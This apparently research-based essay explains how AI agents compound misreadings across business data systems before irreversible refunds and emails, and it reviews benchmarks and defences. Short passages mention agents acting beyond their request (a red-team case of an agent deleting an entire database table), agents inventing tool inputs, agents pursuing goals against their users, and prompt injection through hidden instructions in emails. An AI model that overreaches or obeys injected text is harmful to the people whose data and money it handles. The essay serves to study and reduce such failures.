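# How errors compound when an AI agent works across several data domains and then acts irreversibly

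## The task, the agent and the argument

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and using each result to choose its next step. Businesses give agents office work that involves several computer systems, such as a customer database, a billing system, a contact list and an email account. These systems often define a customer or the end of a month differently, so the agent must repeatedly decide what a name, term, amount or date refers to. It often picks one meaning without telling anyone. According to one argument about agent safety, these choices build on one another, and the result takes effect, as a sent email or a completed payment, before any person has read it.

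Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that an agent differs from a chatbot in choosing its own steps toward the user's goal, with no fixed script. The model runs nothing itself, though. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, code outside the model carries out the request, and the output goes back into the conversation. The model then writes another request or a final answer. It never receives the code behind a tool, only the developer's description and whatever the tool returned. If a fact about the tool appears in neither, the agent may not have it.

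An agent can make dozens of tool calls before it returns the turn to the person, whereas a chatbot does so after every answer. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a cycle that repeats without returning control to the program that started it until the model produces text with no tool call. Unless someone has set up an approval step or watches the calls as they happen, the person who asked for the work first reads about it in the report that follows the last tool call.

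### Queries and actions

Some tool calls are queries, which only read data, such as a search of a customer database. Others are actions, which change something outside the agent, such as updating a record, sending a message or moving money. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with taxes. An agent that estimates last quarter's revenue only reads the financial statements, and if its answer is wrong, a reader may still catch the mistake. An agent that also reconciles the discrepancies and files the return alters accounting records and submits a legally binding document, so its mistakes can bring a penalty or a lawsuit.

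Developers can mark this difference in software. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets them label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the program running the agent can use these labels to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool without labels is assumed to be able to make changes, possibly destructive ones. The labels are only hints, and the protocol doesn't prevent a developer from labelling a tool that deletes files as read-only. The labels can also miss irreversible actions in office work. The protocol contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and a refund and an email both arguably add something, so a developer could honestly label both tools non-destructive even though a sent email can't be taken back.

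### The refund task

Suppose that in early December a manager at a software company tells an agent to refund $40 to every active customer affected by last month's outage, and to email them. The agent can use six systems. It searches the incident log for the outage and the accounts affected, looks up those accounts in the customer database, finds which payments to refund in the billing records, and gets email addresses from the contact list. These steps are all queries. The agent then takes actions, calling the payment service once for each refund and the email service once for each message.

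Each of the six is a data domain, a body of records with its own identifiers, definitions and conventions. A boundary is the point where the agent uses something it found in one domain to query or change another, as when it takes an account number from the incident log and searches the customer database for it. A reading is the meaning the agent gives to a name, term, amount, date or query result when using it. Five readings determine who receives money and mail in this task.

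The time zone comes first because it determines which outage the manager means. Suppose the outage began at 9 p.m. on 30 November in New York, which was 2 a.m. on 1 December in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference time. *Customize the time zone on the Dashboard*, a help page from the payments company Stripe, says that merchants can choose the time zone their dashboard displays, but that times in the data Stripe sends to other software stay in UTC. The manager and the agent can look at the same payment and see different dates. Stripe's financial reports open on the prior month by default, and its page *How report configuration works* says the user can set that month's start and end in either time zone. An agent that searches the log for November in UTC misses the outage. If there was also a smaller incident in November, the search returns that one, and the agent has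 a plausible but wrong outage to work with.

"Active" is harder to interpret, since timestamps alone can't settle what it means. Stripe's *How subscriptions work* lists eight subscription statuses, and "active" does not guarantee that the customer has paid every invoice. A customer on a free trial is "trialing" and can use the service, so the outage affected them, but they may have no payment to refund. A customer whose latest payment failed is "past_due" and may still be using the product. Another customer may have been active during the outage and cancelled two days later because of it. The manager may have meant all of these people or only those in good standing today.

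Next, the agent has to work out which company pays for an account. Zuora's *B2B2C*, guidance from a maker of billing software, distinguishes the subscription owner, which receives the service, from the invoice owner, which receives the bill. If a parent company pays for twelve subsidiaries, "$40 each" comes to $40 or $480, depending on whether the agent counts paying companies or subsidiaries. In either case, the subsidiaries that lost service may receive none of the money, because Stripe's *Create a refund* specifies that a card refund goes back to the card that paid.

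The amount also needs the right unit. Stripe takes a whole number in the smallest currency unit, so $40 is 4000. PayPal's *Refund captured payment* takes a decimal string such as "10.99", so $40 is "40.00". If an agent applies PayPal's convention to Stripe and sends 40, the customer gets 40 cents. If it makes the reverse mistake, it asks PayPal to refund $4,000. Stripe rejects any refund larger than what remains of the original payment, which catches many refunds that are too large but none that are too small. Unlike with "active", the documentation gives the correct answer, but the agent has it only if a developer copied the unit into the tool's description or the agent looks it up.

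Finally, the agent has to choose who receives the email. The person who uses the product and the person who pays for it may both be contacts for the account, and two contacts may share a name. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, give the example of a request to "email Alex about the launch" that leads an agent to email the wrong Alex. They ran 60 office tasks on five models. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but with methods that went straight to action, they acted on the wrong person, document or account in 24 to 26% of runs. Checking whether the agent picked the right tool would have missed all of these errors. They built the tasks around ambiguous and easily confused targets, so the rate doesn't indicate how often such errors occur in ordinary work.

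If each of the five questions has only two plausible answers, the manager's sentence can be read in up to 32 ways, and many of those readings differ in who gets paid and how much.

### Four premises

The argument that this situation is dangerous has four premises:

1. Agents leave readings unresolved at boundaries. They adopt one meaning although the evidence they hold leaves another plausible.
2. Later steps build on those readings.
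3. Nobody can undo some of the actions that follow.
4. Nobody able to notice the error reads the work before commit, the moment an action takes effect outside the agent.

If all four hold, a wrong reading near the start of a task can lead to wrong payments and wrong messages without anyone stopping it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) is the closest published statement of this argument. It names three properties that make agents' mistakes hard to manage: irreversibility, uncertainty that compounds as steps build on an unverified assumption, and the invisibility of the decision to proceed. The last property covers both the agent's silence and the absence of any moment for a human to intervene. Premises 1 and 4 separate these because either can occur without the other. An agent may guess silently while a person still checks the list before money moves, or it may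 flag its guess to someone who has no time to look.

Premise 1 would be false if agents settled or raised every doubt before they acted. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, give three ways to do this for each claim behind an act: the agent's evidence shows that the claim holds, the user has answered the question, or the agent discloses the doubt while someone can still undo the act. In one set of tests, they gave agents tasks such as cancelling a flight for a named passenger when two reservations matched the name. On average, 36 older agents went ahead in 20% of runs when the search listed both matches, and in 54% when it showed one and only counted the other. The newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the counted record and then did not act, so premise 1 is false for those models in that situation.

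The problem returns when the search gives no sign of a second record. When the lookup silently returned only the first match, the same three models acted in 93 to 100% of runs. Adding a note that other records might match cut this to under 15%, but the models then hesitated just as much when only one record existed. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a more careful agent cannot solve this through care alone. If everything the agent is allowed to read is the same whether there is one match or two, it is equally likely to act before asking its first question in both cases. The refund task involves both kinds of uncertainty. A search may well reveal a second contact with the same name, but nothing in a log entry dated 1 December indicates that the manager would count it as November.

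Premise 2 would be false if errors stayed where they arose. That would happen if the agent worked out its target again from the manager's request at every step, or if later systems rejected whatever an earlier mistake produced, as Stripe's cap on refunds does in a small way. Some readings also depend little on earlier ones. Confusing dollars with cents, for example, is the same mistake whether the customer list is right or wrong. But the time zone determines which outage the agent looks up, and the outage determines which accounts, so every later lookup can be correct and still concern the wrong people. Premise 2 is therefore true of some readings at most, and how many is an empirical question.

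The test for premise 3 is whether someone can reverse an action's effects, not just the command. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a software release, where restoring the file on one's own machine does not retract the published version. Ang and colleagues propose letting agents work on disposable, isolated copies of databases and files, which would make premise 3 false inside a company's own systems. Outside services would have to offer something similar, or the agent would have to rehearse against a simulation of them. Neither is available for a customer's inbox. Sent emails and payments still differ in how much of the harm a company can repair afterwards.

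Premise 4 fails if a person who would recognise the mistake sees the work in time. Anthropic lets users require approval before particular actions, but reports that people sometimes tune out when a task brings dozens of prompts. Its coding product therefore also offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. In the refund task, a plan that repeats "refund active customers $40 each" doesn't show any of the interpretations it depends on. A plan that lists the customers, the paying companies and the amounts would give the manager a real chance of noticing a mistake. A clerk who doesn't know Stripe's convention could not notice a mistake in a refund of "4000", even after reading it.

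*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes an oversight design aimed at premises 1 and 4. The agent reviews a plan for ambiguity before carrying it out, and asks the user about any important unresolved choice before doing work that depends on it. The design also includes a review of results at the end of a response, but this comes too late for the refund task because the money has already moved.

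### Attacks and goals of the agent's own

Two better-known dangers, prompt injection and false data planted by an attacker, can produce the same wrong refund. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, so that the agent follows them. Anthropic treats prompt injection as a separate risk from an agent misreading what its user wanted. In the refund task, every record is genuine and the manager is honest, so a filter for hostile content would not detect anything.

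The other danger is an agent that pursues its own goal against its user's wishes. The refund agent, by contrast, is trying to do what the manager asked. Making it more loyal would not help it work out which time zone she meant, and a monitor that watches for deception could approve every step.

Agents do fail in tests even when no one intends harm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which a language model simulated 36 sets of tools across 144 cases and the user never meant harm. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and the failures included inventing a tool's inputs when the request left them out. Those agents are two years old and the tools were simulated, so the figure is a poor estimate for current systems. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's survey of failures also includes a case catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, the company's in-house testers, in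 which an agent asked to "get rid of" a specific record deleted the entire database table.

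## Unresolved interpretations where data domains meet

Testing premise 1 requires a rule for when a reading counts as unresolved. Babu and Indukuri give one for records. For each phrase that refers to something, such as "Alex", they form a candidate set $C(m,S)$, where $m$ is the phrase and $S$ is the current state of the systems. The set contains every person, document or account that remains plausible after the agent has used the rest of the request and whatever the systems hold about each candidate. The phrase is ambiguous when $|C(m,S)| > 1$. If the launch team includes two people named Alex, the set has two candidates. If the directory shows that one of them left the company last year, only one remains.

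The same rule works for words, units and dates. An unresolved interpretation is any reading that an agent uses in a query or an action while the evidence it holds leaves another reading plausible. The refund task contains five kinds:

| Kind | In the refund task | Plausible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Record | the contact who should get the email | the person who uses the product, or the person who pays for it |
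| Term | "active" | subscribed during the outage, or subscribed today |
| Unit | the 40 in a refund request | 40 dollars, or 40 cents |
| Date | "last month" | November in New York, or November in UTC |
| Freshness | a payment that shows no refund | no refund as of now, or none when someone last copied the data |

An agent can easily overlook how old a record is. Suppose a support worker refunds a customer by hand in the morning, and the agent then reads a copy of the billing records that the company updates every midnight. The copy shows no refund, so the agent pays the customer again. The record was accurate at midnight, but the agent treated it as current.

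An unresolved interpretation can turn out to be right. An agent that emails one of two Alexes at random will pick the correct one half the time, but under the definition its interpretation is unresolved either way, because the evidence was the same. An interpretation can also seem resolved and be wrong. If the directory wrongly lists the intended Alex as having left, the agent has one candidate and no visible reason for doubt, and it emails the wrong person.

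The size of the candidate set also distinguishes this problem from related ones. If the set is empty, data are missing, as when the contact list has no address for an account. If the agent uses a value from outside the set, such as an account number it made up, it has fabricated a fact. If it cancels a subscription when the manager wanted a refund, it has chosen the wrong tool, whatever it believed about the customer. Software catches some of these errors far more easily than others. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Beyond Document Retrieval* that a simple check against the list of existing tables and columns can reject a query that refers to an invented one. An agent that chooses the wrong customer passes every such check, because each candidate is a real customer with a valid account number.

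### Why boundaries produce them

Database researchers have used the term "semantic heterogeneity" since the 1980s for databases that disagree about the meaning or intended use of related data. In the 1990s a group at MIT developed an approach called context interchange, in which every data source and every user declares its conventions, such as the currency and scale of a financial figure. A program between them compares the declarations and converts values where they differ, so that a profit of 5,000 in thousands of yen is not mistaken for 5,000 dollars. This works only for declared conventions. An agent often has no declarations to use, so it relies on how similar two names look.

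The most mechanical errors come from identifiers. Ahmed notes that a billing account number, a service identifier and a contract number can all belong to one customer without being interchangeable in a query. Two tables may even use the same column name, one for account numbers and the other for service identifiers. An agent that joins the tables on that column gets a wrong result that looks normal. If only some of the identifiers happen to match, it gets a plausible but incomplete list of customers, and nothing in the output shows that the rest are missing.

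Ordinary business terms cause trouble because departments and companies define them in their own ways. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with a data-agent company's business customers in six industries, who expected the agent to apply their own definitions. For example, a customer might define a "power user" as someone who is above the 80th percentile in feature use, manages several projects and logs in often, a definition no model could work out from the term alone.

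The hardest knowledge to obtain is how one system's categories relate to another's, because often nobody has written it down. Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail and why its a context problem* describes an agent that was asked about hospital readmissions among "our MA members". MA stood for Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the original US Medicare programme. The claims database divided members into "MedicareAdvantage" and "OriginalMedicare", while the enrolment system used "Advantage" and "Traditional". Both systems kept the two groups apart, but the agent combined them under the shared label "Medicare" and calculated a single readmission rate for both groups. The query ran without error, the number passed its first review, and a clinical reviewer noticed the mistake days later.

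Thoughtworks concludes that data agents' critical point of failure is reconciling meanings across systems, and that most companies have no control at that step. Its case illustrates the problem well, but it is a single anecdote from a consultancy that sells data engineering, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Experimental results are more mixed.

### How often agents act on the wrong record

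Babu and Indukuri tested six methods on 60 tasks covering email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Each task required a single decision about which tool to use and on what. They ran each method with five models, for 300 runs per method. Four methods had to act, while the other two could ask a question or decline to proceed. Of the four, the simplest gave the agent the request, the tools and the state of the systems. Two others narrowed the list of tools beforehand, and one retrieved candidate records for the agent to choose from.

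The four methods that had to act produced the 24 to 26% rate of wrong records, and all of these errors came from a few kinds of task. The simplest method made no errors when a request could match several document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records. It chose wrongly in 20% of runs where people or projects shared a name. It was wrong every time in calendar tasks where the right event depended on timing, and the model typically rescheduled an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event.

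It was also wrong every time on truly ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to delete "the old launch plan" when several existed, because it couldn't ask which one was meant and any action counted as an error. The published percentages imply that 5 of the 60 tasks were truly ambiguous and accounted for 25 of the method's 78 wrong actions. Without those tasks, the error rate falls from 26% to about 19%, which is still high for tasks that had a right answer.

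Retrieving the candidates first left the error rate unchanged at 26%. An agent that finds two people named Alex gains little if it must still email one of them.

The two methods that could decline used what Babu and Indukuri call an entity-aware action gate. It sits between the agent's choice of a tool and the execution of that tool, and works as follows:

1. Each tool has a list of things the agent must identify before using it. Sending an email requires a recipient, for example, while an attachment is optional.
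2. For each phrase in the request, the gate retrieves the candidates and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches.
3. The best candidate must score above a minimum, and must also beat the runner-up by a set margin.
4. If every required item passes, the action goes ahead. If any fails, the agent asks a question that names the candidates, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success.

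The margin in step 3 distinguishes this rule from an ordinary confidence threshold. If two people named Alex each score 0.9, both clear a minimum of 0.8, and an agent that took the best match would pick one of them. With a margin, the agent doesn't act because the scores are too close. The experiment only approximated this rule, because Babu and Indukuri prompted the models to compare candidates in a structured way instead of using a calibrated scoring system.

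With the gate, no agent acted on a wrong record, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 31.7%, and to 26% in a stricter version that also had to record evidence for each choice. The less strict gate prevented 78 wrong actions but also stopped 127 runs that the simplest method had got right. Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked an unnecessary question, but they count a question as unnecessary only when the task contained no confusable records. The figures imply that at least 75 of the gate's 205 stops came on tasks with several document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicates, where the simplest method never made a mistake.

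A stop does less harm than a failure, since a user could answer the question in a few seconds and the work would continue. The experiment ended at the question, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have finished. It also doesn't separate the effect of the gate from that of permission to ask, because the other four methods weren't allowed to ask. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the newest models held back without any gate when a search revealed a second match, so the gate may help them less than it helped the older models here.

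### Misreadings among other errors

An agent can read every term correctly and still get the answer wrong. The Data Agent Benchmark (Ma et al.) gives some idea of how often agents succeed on questions that require combining at least two databases. The first version had 54 questions on 12 datasets in four database systems, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 38% correctly on a single attempt. A later version has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and the top score is GPT-5.5's 57%. When agents had five attempts at each question, none answered more than 70% of the questions correctly at least once. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents probably do better.

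The benchmark deliberately includes boundary problems. In 73% of the questions, the agent has to match identifiers that differ between databases. The researchers rewrote a shared identifier such as 123 as "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another, copying a pattern that companies had described to them. About 62% of the questions also need specialist knowledge that the data don't contain.

Ma and colleagues read failed runs to define the types of error, then had GPT-5 sort the rest. Among completed runs with wrong answers, the breakdown was:

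- 57% had a faulty implementation. In one run, code meant to extract a publication year picked up part of a book's ISBN instead.
- 31% had a plan that could not have worked. One agent averaged each book's average rating, when the question called for an average over all the individual ratings.
- 11% used the wrong data, such as looking for a book's language in the description column when another column held it.
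- 1% never got as far as a plan.

Only the third type is clearly a misreading in the sense used here. Some bad plans are arguably misreadings too, since the agent that averaged the averages misunderstood what "average rating" meant. Misreadings therefore account for between 11% and 42% of the wrong answers. The boundary between the types is also uncertain. When GPT-5.4 repeated the sorting, it put 44% under implementation, 42% under planning and 13% under wrong data. A human check of 30 runs agreed fully with GPT-5 on 20. In both models' sortings, faulty code is the largest single problem, so Thoughtworks' claim that reconciling meanings is the critical failure doesn't hold for these questions.

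*RUBICON* (Wenz, Treutwein and colleagues, 2026) reports that models score around 10% on BEAVER, a test modelled on real corporate databases, and only a little over 30% even when the prompt names the right tables and how to join them. In the researchers' own test of seven questions, a GPT-5.2 agent that received an explicit plan naming the sources called the correct ones 71% of the time but answered no questions correctly. They attribute the failures to the last step, in which the model had to match up two passages of prose instead of two tables. The test is very small, but it shows how an agent can find the right data and then fail to combine it.

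However, Ma and colleagues removed ambiguous wording from the benchmark's questions, which is a good reason not to apply its 11% to office work. Whenever two researchers disagreed about what a question meant, they rewrote it and gave it to another colleague, and repeated this until only the intended answer was possible. This is sensible for a benchmark that needs one correct answer per question, but it excludes ambiguous requests like the refund manager's. The benchmark measures how often agents misread clear questions about messy data and provides no estimate for unclear ones.

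*Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026), a summary of a talk by Shankar, reports that agents often wrote a plan at the start and kept to it after the data contradicted it. This finding bears directly on premise 1, because an agent that behaves this way can have evidence against its interpretation and still not revise it. It would then keep its initial guess about which outage the manager meant, even after seeing a log entry that doesn't fit.

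### Records that contradict each other

In the cases so far, the systems mostly describe different things or use different labels. They can also give different values for the same thing. For example, the customer database and the contact list might show different billing addresses for an account because someone updated only one of them.

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,613 questions about 30 simulated workplace projects. When the simulated colleagues correct figures or move deadlines, the old versions remain in chats, emails and reports. Sources disagree in 212 of the questions, and in another 212 the answer depends on the point in time. With the ten records that a search program ranked most relevant, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model overall, answered 36.3% of the questions about disagreeing sources and 32.5% of those about timing. With fifty records, it answered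 55.2% and 56.1%.

The improvement suggests that many of the errors came from missing evidence. Across the whole benchmark, the search program found only 41% of the necessary records when it returned ten results, and 57% when it returned fifty. The models also had to answer from what they received, whereas an agent could have searched again. These scores therefore probably understate what an agent with good search tools would achieve.

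Other errors look like true misreadings, as in two examples where the records settled the answer. In the first, a team had moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September, and the records held both dates. The model correctly gave the current deadline, but gave it again when asked for the previous one. In the second, a revised memo changed an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23, while a project page still showed 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34.

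Lee and colleagues also included 87 questions that the records could not answer. Providing more records had no consistent effect on how often models recognised these questions as unanswerable. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 65.5% with ten records to 72.4% with fifty, while Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 87.4% to 74.7%. Extra records may give an agent the fact it needs, or only something similar that it mistakes for that fact.

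### Whether shared definitions solve the problem

Companies could write their definitions down for agents to use. Sadalage (2026) argues in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* that firms built their data systems for human analysts, who had the context and scepticism to work around bad data, and that agents lack both. He proposes adding a layer that explains what the data means. Two common forms are a semantic layer, which attaches a business name, a description and an exact formula to each piece of data, and an ontology, which also records how business concepts relate to one another. The refund agent could use either to find out what "active" means and which column to look in.

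Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, report the most impressive result. Their agent builds each query from the business names in the semantic layer rather than from the raw tables. A conventional program then translates the query into database code, so the table and column names in the code are real. With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent answered 94.15% of 547 questions on Spider2-snow, a test that uses real corporate databases. The paper's comparison systems without a semantic layer scored between 2% and 31%.

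Kim and colleagues acknowledge that those systems used older models and lacked the expert knowledge that people had written into the layer, so the gap doesn't measure how much the layer contributed on its own. They also warn that people who improve a layer while watching a benchmark score may end up writing the answers into the descriptions. Accuracy was above 94% on three groups of databases but 55.6% on the fourth, which had only 18 questions. Some failures occurred because nobody had added a necessary column to the layer, and an agent confined to the layer has no other way to find it.

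A test at the telecoms company China Unicom gives a fairer comparison because both systems worked with the same company data. *UniDataAgent* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents on 40 real business questions. One used an ontology, while the other searched business documents and had to infer the definitions itself. The ontology agent answered 95% correctly and the document agent 72.5%. Most of the gain came from questions that required a complete comparison across provinces or combined several measures. On the 22 questions that depended mainly on choosing the right measure, population or period, the ontology agent got 20 right and the document agent 18. The ontology agent's two errors on these questions were its only errors in the test. The sample is small, but shared definitions helped least with the kind of question closest to "refund active customers for last month". Duan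 and colleagues evidently expect some of these questions to remain unresolved, since their system asks the user when a necessary business detail is missing or ambiguous.

The newest models seem to gain little from a semantic layer. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares agents with and without one, and reports that the layer changed Opus 5.5's RS score by −1.3 points, from a baseline of 59.8, and GPT-6 Astra's by +0.8, from 59.4. The layer also added an average of 1,605 seconds to GPT-6 Astra's baseline time of 545. Perhaps these models already work out most of what a layer would provide. The score covers more than misreadings, though, so a layer could prevent some of those and still leave the total unchanged.

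Ma and colleagues found something similar when they gave agents written hints about flaws in the data, such as identifiers that don't match between tables. Removing the hints changed scores by at most four percentage points, and two of the three agents did slightly better without them. In one case, an agent had the correct answer but replaced it with a wrong one after reading a hint that applied to other questions about the same data. On another dataset, the agents needed the hints because they never discovered without them that the identifiers were corrupt. Agents given such hints therefore still have to judge whether each one applies to the question.

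Ahmed's experiment suggests that shared definitions can also help an agent recognize when to stop. He compared a design that translates each question straight into a query with one that first checks permissions, identifiers and whether the available data can answer the question. On 21 invented questions, the first design gave eight confidently wrong answers and the second gave none. The two were equally accurate on the questions they both answered, so the improvement came entirely from declining to answer. Each answer took less than half a millisecond, far too fast for a language model, so the experiment tests the logic of the checks but not whether a model would apply them properly.

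### Who can settle the ambiguity

How much shared definitions can help depends on where the missing information is. When the agent's current evidence leaves several plausible readings in the candidate set, the agent can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by reading more of the data it already has access to. In other cases, several readings would remain even if it read everything it is allowed to read, because only the requester knows which one was meant.

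More data can settle most of the refund task's ambiguity over units and freshness. The payment service's documentation gives the unit, and a query to the live service shows whether a customer has already had a refund. A job title may identify the contact who handles billing. The manager's calendar settings probably show her time zone, which makes one meaning of "last month" much more likely, though not certain. A stronger model should do better on all of these because it is more likely to look for this information and to search again when the first result is incomplete.

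If the company has a written refund policy, the agent can look up whether a customer who cancelled after the outage should get $40. Without one, the answer isn't in any of the six systems, and a more capable model couldn't find it either. The same is true of whether a parent company with twelve subsidiaries should receive $40 or $480. Babu and Indukuri's truly ambiguous tasks were of this type.

The requester doesn't always have the answer. In the Medicare case, the analyst knew exactly which members she meant, but the agent lacked information about how the two systems' labels were related. She might not have known this herself. The designers of the two systems each knew half of it. Asking the user works for questions about what she wants, but much less well for questions about how the company's databases fit together. A semantic layer can record how the databases fit together once for everyone,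 but it can't record in advance what each person will want.

A shared definition can keep an agent from asking a question that the requester should have answered. For example, the company's semantic layer might define an active customer as one whose subscription status is "active" today. The agent looks up the term, finds one official meaning and has no reason to ask. The manager meant everyone who lost service but never learns that the list omits customers who left because of the outage.

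## How a reading is carried into later steps

Once an agent has found an account, it tends to call that account "the account" or "it" for the rest of the task and stop using the details that identified it. The link between such a phrase and one particular record is called a binding. Premise 2 depends on what happens to bindings in later steps.

Suppose the software company has two customers called Harbor Dental, one in Boston and one in Denver, and only the Boston practice lost service. In one run, the agent correctly refunds the Boston practice. It then searches the contact list for "Harbor Dental" to get an email address, and writes to the Denver practice because the search lists it first. This is drift, in which the agent starts with the right binding and later silently replaces it with a wrong one.

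In another run, the agent picks Denver when it first searches the customer database and never reconsiders. It refunds Denver, then adds a note about the outage to Denver's record, so one mistake leads to two wrong actions. This is propagation, in which a wrong binding or fact carries over into later steps.

The agent still has to email someone, so it looks up the owner of the Denver account and gets the name of Denver's office manager. The lookup is correct, because she owns that account, but she is the wrong person to email. This is a derived error, a wrong result that comes from a correct lookup on the wrong record. Nothing looks inconsistent, because the refund, card, name and email address all belong to the same real customer. An accurate list of the accounts affected by an outage is also a derived error if the agent picked the wrong outage.

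### Formal definitions

In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) define drift and propagation precisely enough to count them. A workflow, $w$, is a task of several steps. Let $A(w)$ be the steps at which the agent acted and chose the right tool, and $k_1$ the earliest of these. At step $k$, the agent acts on the record $\hat b_k$, and the correct record is $e_k^\star$. The workflow's main record, $e_1^\star$, such as an account, stays the same throughout. It is usually the correct record, but at some steps the correct one is a related record, such as the account's owner. Let $W$ be the steps in $A(w)$ at which the agent acted on a wrong record ($\hat b_k\neq e_k^\star$), and $R$ the steps at which it acted on the right one. Bars count the steps in a set, and $\setminus\{k_1\}$ excludes step $k_1$. Each score is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

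$$\text{Drift}(w)=1 \iff \hat b_{k_1}=e_1^\star \ \text{ and }\ |W\setminus\{k_1\}|\geq 1$$

$$\text{Propagation}(w)=1 \iff \hat b_{k_1}\neq e_1^\star \ \text{ and }\ |W|\geq 2$$

$$\text{Recovery}(w)=1 \iff \hat b_{k_1}\neq e_1^\star \ \text{ and }\ |R\setminus\{k_1\}|\geq 1$$

A workflow drifts if the first action is on the right record and a later action is on a wrong one. It propagates if the first action is on a wrong record and at least one more wrong action follows. It recovers if the first action is wrong and a later action is right. A workflow can both propagate and recover, as when an agent gets two actions wrong and the third right. The definition of propagation is a little loose, because it includes an agent that starts on one wrong account and then jumps to a different wrong account, even though the agent didn't carry the first account over.

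Derived errors have no separate score. If the agent has picked the wrong account $\tilde e_1$, its lookup returns $\text{owner-of}(\tilde e_1)$ instead of $\text{owner-of}(e_1^\star)$. Unless one person owns both accounts, this adds another wrong action to the propagation count.

A workflow can count towards drift or propagation but not both, because its first action is either right or wrong. The two are counted separately because a fix for one can make the other worse, and a combined total can hide this. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds, starting 90 on the right account and 10 on a wrong one. It drifts in 18 of the 90 and recovers in 6 of the 10, so it sends 22 emails to the wrong customer. A rule that froze the first account would prevent all 18 drifts and all 6 recoveries. The total number of wrong emails would fall from 22 to 10, but the number resulting from a wrong first account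 would rise from 4 to 10.

### Planting a wrong record

Babu and Indukuri tested eight models, from Amazon's small Nova Micro to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 invented workflows. These covered four business domains: calendars, customer records, documents and support tickets. There were 40 workflows of each of five types:

- Several meetings share a name, such as "Weekly Sync", and only the first step says which one is meant.
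- A record with the same name and more prominent details appears partway through.
- A later step needs a record that depends on an earlier one, such as an account's owner.
- Three records share a name, and the detail that separates them appears only once.
- Nothing in the request or the data settles which record is meant.

Capable models seldom started these workflows on the wrong record, except in the truly ambiguous ones, so there were few natural errors to trace through later steps. Babu and Indukuri therefore planted an error before the first step by adding a fake earlier turn to the agent's history, in which it had identified the wrong record. They left the 40 truly ambiguous workflows out of the main totals and ran each defence on the other 160 with eight models, for 1,280 runs per defence.

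One defence was an entity lock, which stores the first record the agent settles on and tells the agent to use it in later steps. The others were forms of re-verification, in which a checker works out the target again from the original request instead of trusting the carried value. In the cheapest version, the model Nova Micro received the phrase that first identified the record and a list of all the candidates, but not the history. Its answer replaced the agent's whenever the two differed. The near-ideal checker did the same but had access to the correct answers.

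| Defence | Wrong actions | Needless questions | Workflows fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Entity lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| The same model re-reads the request | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| A second, small model re-reads the request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Near-ideal checker | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions, and the small second model cut it by 79%. With some agents, the small model did slightly better than the near-ideal checker. The checker isn't a strict upper limit because it had information only about the main record and couldn't correct a related one, such as the owner.

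### Why locking cures one error and worsens the other

An entity lock makes the first binding permanent. This keeps the agent from drifting away from a correct binding, but also from recovering from a wrong one. Without a lock, the agent has many chances to recover, because the original request is still in its history and a later step may turn up a detail that doesn't fit the planted record.

The workflows with related records show this most clearly. In one, the user asks the agent to open Northwind Global's account, add a note, change the renewal date and email the owner, Dana. The planted record is a different customer, Northwind Labs, whose owner is Sam. With the lock, the agent adds the note to Labs, changes Labs' renewal date and emails Sam. Across all workflows of this type, the lock raised the number of wrong actions from 61 to 1,011. The unlocked agents probably made so few because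 the request gave the account's full name, which let them ignore the planted record. When three records shared a name and the distinguishing detail appeared only once, the unlocked agents made 407 wrong actions, and the lock raised this to 630.

Locking caused the largest relative increases in wrong actions in some capable models. Opus 4.5 went from 52 wrong actions to 442, a factor of 8.5, while Nova Micro went from 208 to 376. Babu and Indukuri suggest that models like Opus treat the carried record as authoritative. The ratio is also high partly because Opus took few wrong actions without the lock. Its total with the lock was still lower than those of three other models.

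A re-verifier and a drifting agent both work out the target again partway through a task, but the re-verifier uses the words in the request that set the Boston practice apart, while the drifting agent interprets "it" or a bare "Harbor Dental". Starting from the request makes the task easy enough for a weak model. As an agent, Nova Micro acted on the wrong record 208 times. When a separate call to the same model re-read the request at each action, the number fell to 1.

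### What the defences cost

The second model took 718 fewer wrong actions but asked 1,313 more needless questions. The re-verifier never asked anything, so the questions came from the acting agent, perhaps because its history now referred to one record and the correction to another. A step at which the agent asks can't count as a wrong action, so some of the improvement may come from agents stopping to ask rather than acting on the corrected record. The share of workflows done entirely right fell slightly, from 29.2% to 25.2% (last column of the table), which fits this explanation.

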